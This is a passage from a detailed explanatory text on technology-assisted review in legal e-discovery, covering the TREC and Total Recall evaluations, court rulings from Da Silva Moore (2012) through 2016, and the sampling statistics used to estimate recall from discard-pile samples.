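| Mean | | 76.7% / 84.7% / 80.0% | 59.3% / 31.7% / 36.0% |

The largest difference is in precision. The assessors had higher recall than the software-assisted team on two requests and nearly the same recall on a third. The 17-point gap in mean recall comes entirely from the requests about financial forecasts and document destruction. On the other three, the assessors averaged 78% recall and the teams 74%. On the football request, where anyone could recognize a relevant message, the assessors and the software-assisted team did equally well.

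The article became the best-known evidence for the claim that software could do better than people. Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations* includes a 2012 order by federal magistrate judge Andrew Peck that cites the article.

### Objections to the comparison

Grossman and Cormack chose successful teams. The five submissions they studied were among the six, out of 24, that reached an F1 of 70% in 2009. An average for all the software-assisted submissions would have been much lower, and the 2010 results show that a team could use software and miss more than three-quarters of the relevant messages. Their article's title claims only that technology-assisted review "can be" more effective. They asked whether exhaustive reading by people is always the best available method, and a few counterexamples are enough to show that it isn't, but not that a typical product would beat a typical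 team of lawyers.

The assessors were also a weak stand-in for a real review team. They were not the case's own lawyers, some were volunteers, and they had less reason to be careful than attorneys whose client might face sanctions. In a real case, a more senior lawyer often rereads documents marked responsive before the client hands them over, which would remove many of the false positives that lowered the assessors' precision. The estimates also gave great weight to a few mistakes among the messages every team had rejected. These objections affect precision more than recall, since a second reader of the selected documents cannot recover those the first reader rejected.

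Grossman and Cormack could reply that companies hire the same kind of contract reviewers for real cases. They also examined the assessors' errors, attributed most to inattention or misunderstanding, and found only a small share reasonably debatable. That supports their view that the low scores reflected poor reading, not just different opinions of relevance. But the reviewers at Verizon, who worked on a real government request, also disagreed with later teams, so stronger motivation is unlikely to remove the problem.

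The two authors' roles are a further reason for caution. Cormack worked on the Waterloo submissions, and Grossman was the Topic Authority for the request about document destruction, which H5 had handled. She defined relevance for that request and ruled on the appeals. The 2009 appeals were not blind. Teams gave written reasons for overturning an assessor's decision, and the assessors had no chance to reply. The whole recall gap comes from two requests, one that Cormack's team had worked on and one that Grossman had judged. This doesn't mean that either of them acted improperly, and H5 and Waterloo had to follow the same rules as everyone else, but the comparison needed an independent repeat with a human team that could appeal too.

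There were only five requests, all for the same fictional lawsuit and the same company's email. With so few, the mean depends heavily on which requests the organizers happened to write.

*Humans Against the Machines* (2020), by Keeling, Chhatwal and two colleagues, argues that lawyers still review documents better than algorithms and that the earlier studies did not justify the opposite conclusion. They wanted attorneys to read the documents the software selects before they are produced. Two of the four worked for Ankura, a consulting firm that advises on document review, so this side of the debate had commercial interests too. Their argument is strongest on precision and on judgments such as privilege. It is weaker on recall, because attorneys who read only the selected documents never see the rest.

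### Which documents should train the model

Cormack and Grossman next asked how a review should choose its training documents. Many lawyers thought random selection was fairest, since nobody could then influence the model by picking the examples. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2014) compared three methods on eight reviews, four from the 2009 Legal Track and four from real legal matters.

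Two of the methods were versions of TAR 1.0. In passive learning, people code training documents chosen at random or by keyword search rather than by the software. In simple active learning, also called uncertainty sampling, the software picks the training documents whose classification is least certain. The third method was continuous active learning, or TAR 2.0, starting from a keyword search.

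The experiment used a program instead of live reviewers. The program selected documents, looked up stored decisions on their relevance, and passed these to the model as if a person had just coded them. Cormack and Grossman could then count how many documents a person would have had to read, during training and afterwards, to reach any given level of recall.

Training on random samples required reviewers to read the most documents. Starting with a keyword search instead reduced the work significantly, and the two active methods, uncertainty sampling and continuous active learning, reduced it further. Continuous active learning generally did better than uncertainty sampling, though less consistently than it did better than passive learning. When relevant documents are scarce, reviewers using random samples read many irrelevant ones only to train the model. With continuous active learning, lawyers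 also don't have to decide when the model is trained well enough to stop, a decision they found difficult.

The simulation could report recall at every point because the relevance decisions were already on file, which is never the case when a lawyer has to decide when to stop a real review. Counting documents also treats every decision as equally expensive. If a senior lawyer codes the training set and cheaper reviewers do the rest, the method that requires reviewing the fewest documents may not cost the least. Finally, stored decisions don't change with the order of the documents, whereas a tired person might judge the thousandth document differently from the first.

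Cormack and Grossman had a direct financial interest in the result because they hold patents on continuous active learning and registered its name as a trademark. Others can test the part of the work that used TREC data, but the four real matters were confidential.

### The Total Recall Track, 2015–2016

The Total Recall Track tested this approach with outside teams. Adam Roegiest, Cormack, Grossman and Charles Clarke coordinated it in 2015. Teams submitted documents to a central server, which immediately returned a stored decision on whether each was relevant. They tried to find nearly all the relevant documents while submitting as few others as possible. Teams could use fully automatic systems or let people help choose the documents. The e-Discovery Team, which included the lawyer Ralph Losey, entered in 2015 with commercial software and a method that combined machine ranking with a person's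 own searches.

The organizers provided an automatic baseline, a continuous active learning program that needed no human guidance beyond the server's answers. In 2016, they used R-precision to compare it with two human-assisted efforts. If a topic has R relevant documents, R-precision is the share of the first R documents submitted that are relevant, and at that point recall and precision are equal. For a topic with 1,000 relevant documents, a system that finds 710 of them in its first 1,000 submissions scores 0.71.

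The baseline scored 0.71, and the human-assisted efforts scored 0.67 and 0.51. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017), in *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review*, checked whether chance, departures from the rules, bias in the evaluation or disagreements about relevance could explain this ranking. They found no evidence that any of these would have reversed it. However, some of the same researchers had developed the baseline's method, organized the contest and carried out the check.

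Every team received its relevance decisions from the server, so the experiment compared ways of choosing which document to look at next. It did not measure whether people or machines judge relevance more accurately. Two human-assisted efforts are too few to establish that all such help is useless, but they do show that a skilled searcher's involvement does not guarantee a better search. This matters when a party offers its expert's experience as evidence that a review was thorough.

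### Scores without certificates

TREC never certified a product or an individual review. Each score was for one submission by particular people on one request, and it did not carry over to the next case. Waterloo's four submissions in the 2011 comparison had recall between 67% and 87%. In 2010, a different Waterloo group, with some advice from Cormack, had recall of 2%, 13% and 17% on its three requests.

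In a 2008 decision quoted in that year's track overview, the federal judge Paul Grimm expected the track to identify reliable methods, and wrote that following its recommendations would support a party's claim to have searched reasonably. Oard and colleagues complained that vendors made marketing claims "well beyond what we are presently able to measure". NIST's conditions of participation barred teams from using TREC results in advertising.

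In 2010, Oard and colleagues discussed what a certifying body might do and noted that e-discovery had no direct model for one. They looked to ISO 9000, a family of international standards under which an auditor checks that a company measures and controls the quality of its work. Each review company would choose measures suited to its own process, and the certifier would examine how it carried them out. Companies would then be free to change their methods, which a fixed test might discourage. But a company can hold an ISO certificate and still do poor work on a particular review, so a lawyer who hired a certified company would still need to measure that review's recall.

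## How courts came to allow machine-ranked review, 2012–2016

In October 2011, Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in Manhattan, wrote in a legal technology magazine that he knew of no reported decision on whether lawyers could use software to code documents. He thought many lawyers were waiting for one, and he issued it himself four months later. By the end of 2016, judges in the United States, Ireland, England and Australia had let parties use TAR, which lawyers then usually called predictive coding. Most of these judges gave permission before anyone had measured a result in the case.

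### The protocol in Da Silva Moore v. Publicis

Five women sued the advertising group Publicis and its US public relations subsidiary, MSL, alleging that the company paid women less than men, promoted them more slowly and singled them out in a reorganization. MSL held about three million emails from some 30 employees whose files the parties had agreed to search. A district judge had referred the pretrial disputes to Peck, a magistrate judge, as federal judges often do.

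In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (Peck, 2012), MSL first proposed to train the software and then read and produce only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at an estimated cost of $200,000, or $5 per document. Peck called this a "pig in a poke". He wanted to see the results before anyone chose a cutoff, because stopping at 40,000 might leave many highly responsive documents behind. The protocol he ordered on February 17, 2012 had five stages.

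| Stage | What MSL's lawyers would read | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all the emails | 2,399 documents | To provide a baseline for recall and precision, and to help train the software |
| Keyword searches | Top-ranked matches for MSL's terms, and 4,000 random matches for the plaintiffs' terms | To complete the seed set, the first group of training documents |
| Up to seven training rounds | At least 500 documents suggested by the software in each round | To correct its mistakes and improve its ranking |
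| Random sample of the discard pile | 2,399 documents | To estimate what the software had missed |
| Final review | Every document predicted to be responsive | To decide what to produce |

MSL could stop training early if a round changed the number of documents predicted to be responsive by less than 5% and found no new "hot" (highly relevant) documents. It could also ask the court for relief if the last round returned more than 40,000 documents. If its lawyers read 40,000 documents in the final review, they would have read about 2% of the emails in all.

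The plaintiffs could see far more than a requesting party usually does. In the first four stages, MSL had to show them its coding decisions and every document its lawyers read, apart from privileged ones. These included documents MSL considered irrelevant, which the plaintiffs would later return. The plaintiffs could dispute any coding decision and go to the judge if the parties couldn't settle it. They had five days to object after receiving the sample from the discard pile, and MSL could not begin the final review until the parties or the court had resolved any objection.

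The parties chose a sample of 2,399 documents because a random sample of that size estimates a proportion of the collection to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. But they planned to use the first sample both to measure the software and to train it. This is fine if the sample is used only to estimate how many responsive documents the collection holds. If the lawyers had also calculated recall as the share of the sample's responsive documents that the software identified, the figure would have been too high, because the software had already been trained on those documents. A separate control set would have avoided this.

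### The plaintiffs' objections

The parties disagreed about whether the plaintiffs had accepted predictive coding. The plaintiffs' consultant told Peck in January 2012 that they did not object to its use, and their vendor called itself a big proponent of the technology. Peck therefore treated the dispute as one about how to carry out the review. But the plaintiffs recorded in the protocol that they objected to all of it, and later told the district judge that they had never agreed.

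In *Plaintiffs' Rule 72(a) Objection to the Magistrate's February 8, 2012 Discovery Rulings* (2012), the plaintiffs argued that MSL held nearly all the evidence and that courts had traditionally given employees who alleged discrimination broad access to an employer's records. A method that missed responsive emails would therefore hurt them much more than it would hurt MSL.

Their main complaint was that the protocol had no standard for deciding whether the review had worked. It did not define relevance, explain how MSL would calculate recall and precision, or set a passing score. For example, they said, if the lawyers found 20 relevant documents among the 2,399 sampled from the discard pile, the protocol did not establish whether that was acceptable.

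The example's low elusion rate, 0.8% (20 out of 2,399), still implies roughly 25,000 missed documents in a discard pile of about three million emails. Even if MSL had produced 40,000 documents, all of them responsive, its recall would have been only about 62%. The protocol left the parties to argue later about whether this was enough.

The plaintiffs also objected to the stopping rule for training. MSL's side had told the court that it had simply picked the 5% threshold and that there was "no science to it". The plaintiffs' expert pointed out that the software company's own patent suggested reading 10% to 35% of a collection, which here meant 300,000 to one million documents. MSL replied that it wasn't prepared to read a million documents in the first phase, and that it had worked with its vendor on a modified process that it could defend, with a more reasonable number of documents. The plaintiffs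 took this to mean that cost had determined the method.

The plaintiffs also wanted Peck to apply the test for expert testimony before approving a new search method. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as interpreted by the Supreme Court in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), requires a trial judge to exclude unreliable expert testimony. The vendors' specialists had spoken at Peck's hearings without taking an oath, and nobody had examined their qualifications or cross-examined them. Peck pointed out that the plaintiffs had never asked for any of this.

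The objection had some support in earlier decisions. In 2008 another magistrate judge, John Facciola, had written that lay people could not judge whether search terms were adequate, and that a lawyer challenging them needed evidence that met Rule 702. Peck had quoted that passage with approval in a 2009 decision about keywords. The plaintiffs also cited the TREC experiments, in which they said the accuracy of predictive coding had ranged from 10% to 67%. They claimed that TREC had set reliability standards for search methods, but it had only scored individual submissions.

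### Peck's answers

Peck issued his written opinion on February 24, two days after the plaintiffs filed their objections. He rejected their claim that MSL's lawyers had to certify the production as complete, because Rule 26(g) requires this only for initial disclosures. He added that no lawyer could honestly certify completeness with more than three million emails, whatever search method they used.

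Peck also held that Rule 702 and *Daubert* do not apply to how a party searches for documents. They govern evidence at trial, and nobody would offer the emails to a jury as the output of a scientific process. An email's admissibility would depend on the email itself, for example on whether it was hearsay, and not on how MSL had found it. This reasoning is persuasive for the emails that MSL produced. But the plaintiffs were worried about the emails the software missed, and the reasoning doesn't help with those because no one would ever offer them at trial. The ruling meant that a party could use a search method without first proving to a court that it met the reliability standard for expert evidence.

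Peck considered the demand for a passing score premature. The acceptable number of missed documents would depend on how many responsive ones MSL found, what the search cost, and whether the case grew into a class action. It would also depend on what the missed documents contained, since one "hot" email in the discard sample might require more training, while several that repeated known facts might not matter. This is a good reason not to rely on a percentage alone, but leaving the standard open also favored MSL. By the time the parties argued over the result, MSL would have spent its budget and could say that further work was disproportionate. The plaintiffs had some protection, because they could object before the final review began and Peck promised to order more training rounds if the software had not stabilized.

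Peck approved the protocol because of the parties' agreement, the size of the collection, the cost of the alternatives, the openness of MSL's process, and his view that TAR was better than either keyword search or reading everything. He compared the usual way of choosing keywords to the children's card game "Go Fish", in which players guess what their opponents hold. In this case, the word "training" alone matched 165,208 emails. He cited Blair and Maron's finding that keyword searches had 20% recall, and called it a myth that manual review was the "gold standard".

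Peck's evidence for that last point was weaker than he suggested. He relied on the Verizon study and on Grossman and Cormack's 2011 article without discussing the weaknesses of either comparison, though he did note Grossman and Cormack's warning that some technology-assisted reviews are better than others. Neither study had tested MSL's protocol. They supported only the modest claim that some software, used by some teams, could match or beat ordinary human review, which was enough to justify trying the technology under supervision. Peck said he was not endorsing any vendor or product, and that the same protocol might not suit another case.

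### The district judge's review

District Judge Andrew Carter upheld Peck's rulings in April 2012. He could reverse them only if they were clearly erroneous or contrary to law, so he did not have to decide whether he would have approved the protocol himself. According to *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding*, a summary by the law firm K&L Gates, Carter thought Peck had considered both the advantages and pitfalls of the software, and that the protocol contained standards for measuring reliability. He observed that no review tool "guarantees perfection". The plaintiffs could come back to court if the method failed or the samples were too small, but he considered it "speculative" to call the method unreliable at that stage.

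A memorandum from the law firm Paul Weiss, *Judge Carter Adopts Magistrate Judge Peck's Order* (2012), called the ruling measured and cautious. Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *Another Step Forward* welcomed the decision but acknowledged that both judges had reserved judgment on whether the approach was reliable.

The plaintiffs had also asked Peck to withdraw from the case. They objected to his dealings with one of MSL's lawyers, his earlier writing in favor of predictive coding, and his appearances on conference panels that vendors of the software had helped sponsor. In November 2012, Carter refused to remove him. According to *Da Silva Moore*, a post on K&L Gates's e-discovery blog, Carter found no bias or appearance of bias.

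### When the other side objects

Peck called his decision "relatively easy" because the parties had agreed to use the software. James Chamblin, a Virginia state judge, decided a harder case the same week as Carter's ruling. Three hangars at the Dulles Jet Center had collapsed in a 2010 snowstorm, and aircraft owners and their insurers had sued the hangars' builders and owners, along with dozens of subcontractors and suppliers. Jones Day's *Predictive Coding* (2012) noted the unlikely setting, a local courthouse that did not accept electronic filings. White & Case's *E-Discovery Update* put the defendants' electronic files at about two million documents.

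The plaintiffs in *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation* objected to predictive coding, so the defendants filed a *Memorandum in Support of Motion for Protective Order* (2013) asking the judge to approve it. They estimated that people reading every document would find about 60% of the responsive ones and that keyword searches would find only 20%. The first figure matches Grossman and Cormack's average for the TREC assessors, and the second matches Blair and Maron's result. The defendants proposed to treat recall of 75% or more as acceptable, so unlike MSL, they had set a score in advance that their opponents could hold them to.

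The three-quarters target was based on a comparison with other methods, and neither study behind it had measured a producing party's review in a real case. It was a reasonable goal by the standards of the time, but the research did not show that a search became adequate at that level.

Chamblin allowed the defendants to proceed in a one-paragraph order, which Reed Smith (2012) thought was the first to permit predictive coding without the agreement of all parties. He did not adopt the 75% target. K&L Gates noted in *Virginia State Court Judge Allows Defendants to Use Predictive Coding* that he left the plaintiffs free to object once they had received the documents.

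Other judges took the same approach. In *Dynamo Holdings v. Commissioner* (2014), the US Tax Court let a taxpayer use predictive coding although the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) called the technology unproven. The judge wrote that the IRS could seek further production if it believed the taxpayer's response was incomplete.

### Changing the method partway through

In *Progressive v. Delaney* (2014), an insurer lost the right to use TAR because it had departed from the protocol both sides had agreed on for reviewing its files. Progressive was in a dispute with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which takes over failed banks, about insurance for a bank's former directors and officers. Search terms reduced about 1.8 million documents to 565,000, and Progressive chose to have its lawyers read those. When this proved too slow and expensive, Progressive switched to predictive coding without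 the agency's consent or the court's permission.

The agency objected that it knew too little about the process and that the search terms had already removed most of the collection. Magistrate Judge Peggy Leen refused to let Progressive continue and ordered it to hand over the nonprivileged documents that matched the search terms, without first removing the irrelevant ones. She wrote that she would readily have approved predictive coding if the parties had agreed on an open process at the start.

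Leen enforced the agreement and criticized Progressive for its lack of openness, but she did not find that the software had worked badly. The remedy burdened both sides, since Progressive lost control over which irrelevant documents it disclosed and the agency had to search hundreds of thousands of files for what it needed.

A court could still allow a late change of method. Also in July 2014, in *Bridgestone Americas v. IBM*, a magistrate judge in Tennessee allowed Bridgestone, over IBM's objection, to apply predictive coding to more than two million documents that search terms had already selected. He acknowledged that he was letting the company change methods partway through, and said that openness about the process would therefore be critical. The two cases differed mainly in the producing party's conduct, since Bridgestone asked before it switched.

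### "Black letter law"

In March 2015, Peck wrote in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, a dispute between two mining companies over iron ore rights in Guinea, that it was now "black letter law", meaning a settled rule, that courts will permit a producing party to use TAR if it wants to. The parties had agreed on a protocol, so he did not need to decide what would happen if one of them objected. He was also relying on decisions by trial judges, including himself, which do not bind other courts. He was right about the trend, but those decisions were not strictly enough to make the rule settled.

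He added that courts should not hold TAR to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review. If a party had to fight over every detail of its software but could use untested keywords without explanation, it might choose the keywords to avoid the legal fees. This reasoning about incentives is sound, but it takes the low level of checking on older methods as given, when a court could also have required parties to test those methods properly.

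### When the producing party refuses

In February 2012, Peck had mentioned a harder question, whether a court should make an unwilling party use TAR. Magistrate Judge Nan Nolan in Chicago then had that question before her in *Kleen Products v. Packaging Corporation of America*. The plaintiffs accused makers of containerboard, which is used to make cardboard boxes, of fixing prices. The manufacturers had searched their files with keywords and tested the results by sampling, but the plaintiffs wanted them to start again with predictive coding.

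Nolan heard witnesses from both sides over two days and then pressed the parties to negotiate. She pointed them to the Sedona Conference's principle that the producing party is best placed to choose how to search its own files. The plaintiffs withdrew the demand in August 2012, so Nolan never ruled on it. By then the manufacturers had largely finished their review, and starting again would have been expensive even if the other method was better.

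Peck answered the question four years later in *Hyles v. New York City* (2016). Pauline Hyles, a city employee who alleged discrimination, wanted the city to use continuous active learning, but the city preferred keyword search. Peck agreed that TAR would generally be cheaper and better, and said he would have liked the city to use it. He still refused to order it, relying on the same Sedona principle.

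He wrote that the city did not have to use the best tool. Its search had to be reasonable and proportionate, and if Hyles later showed that the production was deficient, the city might have to redo the search. He added that TAR might one day be so common that refusing to use it would be unreasonable, but that it was not yet that common.

The ruling protects the party that knows its own files and pays for the search. But Hyles had little way to show that the city had missed anything, since she couldn't see what its keywords had left out. Her right to challenge the result was much less useful without some way to test it.

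### Ireland, England and Australia

Irish and English judges reached similar conclusions under different rules. In *Irish Bank Resolution Corporation v. Quinn* (2015), the successor to a failed Irish bank was suing members of the Quinn family over an alleged scheme to put property beyond its reach. It wanted to use TAR on about 680,000 documents, and the family objected. Mr Justice Fullam of the Irish High Court found that no rule required people to read every document. He accepted evidence, including the American research, that predictive coding was at least as accurate as manual review for large collections. He concluded that a party could meet its obligations with TAR, provided the process was sufficiently transparent.

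*Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property* (2016), in the English High Court, involved 17.6 million files, or 3.1 million after duplicates were removed. Both sides wanted to use predictive coding and asked Master Matthews, a judge who deals with procedural matters, to approve it. He cited *Da Silva Moore* and the Irish decision. Manual review would cost several million pounds, while estimates for the software ran from about £180,000 to £470,000. The claims were worth tens of millions. He found no evidence that the software would produce less accurate disclosure than people would. The trial was more than a year away, which left time to try another method if the software did not work well.

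A few months later, in *Brown v. BCA Trading* (2016), another English court approved predictive coding although one side preferred keyword searches. The Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, accepted TAR in December 2016 in *McConnell Dowell v. Santam*.

### What the courts had accepted

In each of these cases, the judge decided before or during the review whether a party could use a method. None of the judges found that a particular program had achieved an adequate result. Fullam came closest to a general finding about accuracy, but he was comparing the technology with manual review and had not seen its output in that case. The lawyers remained responsible for making a reasonable inquiry, and judges assumed that the requesting party would complain if the documents it received were inadequate.

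This made it possible to approve TAR with little evidence. A judge only had to know that the software was a sensible choice compared with keywords or an unaffordable manual review, not that it would find 75% of the responsive documents. That reasoning is defensible for choosing which method to try, since a party has to use something and the alternatives also miss documents, but it is poor support for the claim that a completed review was good. Vendors and lawyers later described TAR as "court-approved", which was true in the sense that judges had allowed it, but those judges had not verified a product.

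Grossman and Cormack (2020) reported in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* that no organization had set standards for technology-assisted review or certified particular tools and protocols. They wrote that courts in several countries had by then accepted the technology in principle, but that lawyers still disagreed about what made a process reasonable and how to tell whether its result was reasonable.

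### From training documents to results

The early disputes concerned the examples used to train the software. At the first conference in *Da Silva Moore*, Peck warned MSL that it would have to give the plaintiffs its seed set, including the documents it had marked as not responsive. If MSL's lawyers wrongly rejected an email about promotions, the software might reject thousands like it. An opponent who saw the example could correct the mistake before the software repeated it.

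Producing parties disliked disclosing their seed sets. The rules entitle an opponent to relevant documents, but a seed set also includes irrelevant ones, which may contain trade secrets or embarrassing personal information. In 2013 a federal judge in Indiana, Robert Miller, declined to order the medical device company Biomet to identify its seed documents. He criticized Biomet's lack of cooperation but found that he had no authority to compel disclosure.

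Continuous active learning (TAR 2.0) weakened the case for disclosure. Errors in the training documents can affect the whole result in TAR 1.0, but in TAR 2.0 the first few examples soon become a small part of the training. Peck noted in *Rio Tinto* that the choice of seed documents mattered much less with this method. He suggested that a requesting party could instead look for gaps in the production, ask for an estimate of recall at the end, or have someone check a sample of the discard pile.

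In *Continuous Active Learning for TAR*, Grossman and Cormack (2016) argued that even in a TAR 1.0 review, the requesting party would gain more from having its opponent feed the final coding decisions back into the software and look for further documents than from litigating over the seed set. They compared a good review to making popcorn, where the cook waits for the popping to slow and then looks for unpopped kernels. The parties, they argued, should ask how many responsive documents remained and whether any were new or important. Grossman and Cormack had a stake in the method they recommended, and Grossman also served as special master in *Rio Tinto*, but their argument does not depend on their product, because a test of the result can catch a failure from any cause, including a bad seed set.

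Such a test cannot detect a narrow reading of the request if the producing party's lawyers also judge the sample. Suppose they count 5,000 documents as responsive and find 4,000 of them, so they report 80% recall. If the requesting party would have counted those 5,000 and another 3,000, recall on its reading is only 50%. Under the *Da Silva Moore* protocol, the plaintiffs would at least have seen the coding decisions and could have disputed them. A requesting party that accepts a recall figure instead of access to the training documents loses that opportunity, unless it can see the documents used to calculate the figure.

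## Estimating what a review missed by reading a sample

As lawyers turned from arguing about training documents to judging a review by its result, producing parties needed to estimate recall without reading everything they had left out. They usually read a random sample and scale up the number of responsive documents in it. This is easy when responsive documents are common, but they are often rare, and a random sample then contains very few.

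### Sampling the whole collection

Early protocols called for a random sample of the whole collection before the review began. Lawyers code the sampled documents, and after the review they count how many of the responsive ones it found. If the sample contains 100 responsive documents and the review found 80 of them, estimated recall is 80%.

Another random sample would give a slightly different figure. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in, for example, 95% of all possible samples. For a proportion p estimated from n documents, the 95% interval extends on either side of p by about

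margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The margin is widest when p is 50%, so lawyers plan for that value when they can't predict recall. For a margin of five percentage points, they need n = 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05², which rounds up to 385.

The n in this formula counts only the responsive documents in the sample, because irrelevant documents don't affect recall. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) point out in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* that if 1% of the collection is responsive, lawyers have to read about 38,500 random documents to find 385 responsive ones. At 50 documents an hour, that takes 770 hours before the review itself begins. At 10% prevalence, 3,850 documents are enough. Lawyers who are sure that recall will be close to 80% can plan for 246 responsive documents instead of 385, but at 1% prevalence that still means reading 24,600.

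Yang and colleagues describe an "odd fixation" in e-discovery on samples of 2,399 documents, the size used in *Da Silva Moore*. A sample that size estimates prevalence with a margin of error of two percentage points. But if only 1% of documents are responsive, the sample will contain about 24 of them, and a recall estimate of 80% will have a margin of about 16 points.

Some lawyers tried to save reading by using the sample only to estimate how many responsive documents the collection held, then counting down from that total as reviewers found them. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, call this method seriously flawed. Oard and Webber give the example of a collection of 500,000 documents, of which 5,000 are responsive. In 95% of cases, a random sample of 2,400 documents would give an estimated total between 3,172 and 7,190. If the review had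 found 4,000 responsive documents, its true recall would be 80%, but the countdown method could put it anywhere from 56% to 126%. If the estimated total is too high, reviewers may read the whole collection without reaching their target.

### The elusion test

Once reviewers have read the documents the software selected, the producing party knows how many responsive documents it has found but not how many it missed. The elusion test therefore draws its whole sample from the discard pile. Lewis and colleagues note that lawyers have been the main users of the measure, and they cite Roitblat's 2007 article in *Search and Information Retrieval Science*, published three years before his Verizon study.

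The sample has to come from the discard pile. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that no amount of checking among the selected documents can put a useful limit on what is missing. Two collections could have identical selected documents, even if nothing in the first discard pile is responsive and everything in the second is. A lawyer who reads only the selected documents would see the same thing in both cases and have to reach the same conclusion.

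The producing party multiplies the elusion rate by the size of the discard pile to estimate the number of missed documents, and then calculates

recall = found ÷ (found + missed)

Suppose a collection holds one million documents and the lawyers sample 1,500 from the discard pile. Six of them, or 0.4%, are responsive. The table shows the estimated recall for a review that found 40,000 responsive documents and for one that found 4,000, assuming for simplicity that all other documents are in the discard pile.

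| Responsive documents found | Discard pile | Estimated missed | Estimated recall | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 960,000 | 3,840 | 91% | 83% to 97% |
| 4,000 | 996,000 | 3,984 | 50% | 32% to 73% |

The two reviews have the same elusion result, but one probably found nine-tenths of the responsive documents and the other may have found only a third.

The intervals come from the exact Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the binomial distribution directly. With six responsive documents among 1,500, the true elusion rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.87%. The simpler formula with 1.96 would give 0.08% to 0.72% and raise the bottom of the first recall interval from 83% to 85%, an error that favors the producing party. Oard and Webber warn that this formula is unreliable for proportions far from 50%, as elusion rates always are.

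These intervals cover only the sampling error in the discard pile. They are calculated as if the 40,000 documents were correctly coded, so they leave out any responsive documents that reviewers read and wrongly rejected. This is why the court order in *Broiler Chicken* (2018) also required samples of the documents people had read. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article published by ACEDS, a professional association for e-discovery specialists, criticizes elusion-only testing for the same reason.

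### Sampling on both sides

If a producing party plans to hand over a TAR 1.0 result unread, its lawyers also need to sample the selected documents to estimate how many are responsive. Suppose the software selected 50,000 documents and 400 of a sample of 500 were responsive, which suggests that 40,000 of the 50,000 are. As before, the lawyers find six responsive documents among 1,500 sampled from the other 950,000. Estimated recall is still 91%, but the numbers of responsive documents found and missed are now both uncertain.

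For years nobody had an exact interval for this case. Oard and Webber reported in 2013 that Webber had compared nine approximate formulas and found that only those based on one Bayesian method were unbiased. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari have since given a guaranteed lower limit. They combine the smallest plausible number of relevant documents found with the largest plausible number missed, allowing a 2.5% chance of error on each. In this example, the review found at least 38,100 and missed at most about 8,300, so the lawyers can be 95% confident that recall is at least 82%. Most of the nine-point gap between that limit and the estimate comes from uncertainty about how many relevant documents are in the discard pile.

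Dividing the sample in this way can also reduce the reading needed. In Oard and Webber's collection of 500,000 documents, the software had selected 5,000, half of them responsive. Drawing a tenth of the 2,400 sampled documents from those 5,000 narrowed the range of estimates for the total number of responsive documents by almost a quarter, compared with a simple random sample. A divided sample of about 1,360 documents would have been as precise as a simple random sample of 2,400.

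### Choosing the size of an elusion sample

Review software typically asks for a confidence level and a margin of error, then picks the sample size. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, by Lilith Bat-Leah of the review company Epiq, gives an example of how this goes wrong. With 100,000 documents in the discard pile, a 95% confidence level and a five-point margin lead to a sample of 383. Five of those are responsive, which implies that the review missed between 400 and 3,000 responsive documents. Recall would be at least 91% if the review had found 30,000 responsive documents, but might be only 57% if it had found 4,000.

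Bat-Leah starts from the recall the party needs. If the review found 4,000 responsive documents and recall must be at least 75%, it can have missed at most 1,333, because 4,000 is 75% of 5,333. In a discard pile of 100,000, that is an elusion rate of 1.33%. The lawyers then choose a sample large enough to show that the true rate is below this limit. If they expect a rate of about 0.65%, they need to sample 1,078 documents and find no more than seven responsive ones. In her example they find three, which gives an estimated recall between 83% and 99%. She calculates that a sample of the whole collection would have needed about 5,000 documents to give a five-point margin.

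The saving is real, but the method requires guessing the elusion rate before testing it. If the guess is too low, the sample will be too small to establish the result. Her calculation also assumes that documents are coded without error.

### When the sample contains nothing

Lawyers often hope for a sample with no responsive documents, but the discard pile may still contain some after such a result. If a share p of the pile is responsive, the chance of drawing n documents and finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a result close to 3 ÷ n. After a sample of n documents with none responsive, one can therefore be 95% confident that p is no higher than 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

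When lawyers find no responsive documents in a sample of 1,500, the limit is 0.2%, so up to about 1,900 responsive documents could remain in a discard pile of 960,000. The sample therefore supports a recall of at least 95% for the review that found 40,000 responsive documents, but only 67% for the review that found 4,000.

Some protocols turn this into a pass-or-fail test called accept on zero, which a review fails if the sample contains even one responsive document. The test can be too harsh on a good review. If the first review had missed only 480 documents, for a recall of almost 99%, a random sample of 1,500 from its discard pile would still have a 53% chance of containing at least one responsive document. A test that allows a few responsive documents, and uses a larger sample to compensate, is fairer to good reviews.

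Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate how large a clean sample, one containing no responsive documents, must be. To be 95% confident that it missed fewer than m responsive documents in a discard pile of N, the producing party needs to sample about 3 × N ÷ m documents. For example, if the discard pile holds about a million documents, a review that found 40,000 responsive documents can have missed no more than 4,444 to show 90% recall, and a clean sample of about 650 is enough. A review that found 4,000 can have missed no more than 444, so the lawyers have to read about 6,700.

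They also prove that no test can do much better. A test that accepts a perfect review 95% of the time, and wrongly accepts a bad one no more than 5% of the time, must read on average at least 30% as many discarded documents as the simple sample. This minimum applies even to tests that choose each document in light of the earlier ones or include every selected document. The proof covers tests that assume nothing about where the missed documents lie and whose judgments contain no errors. A party that offers to validate a low-prevalence review with a few hundred documents is therefore accepting a weak guarantee or relying on an assumption about its software.

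### Why stopping at the first pass biases the result

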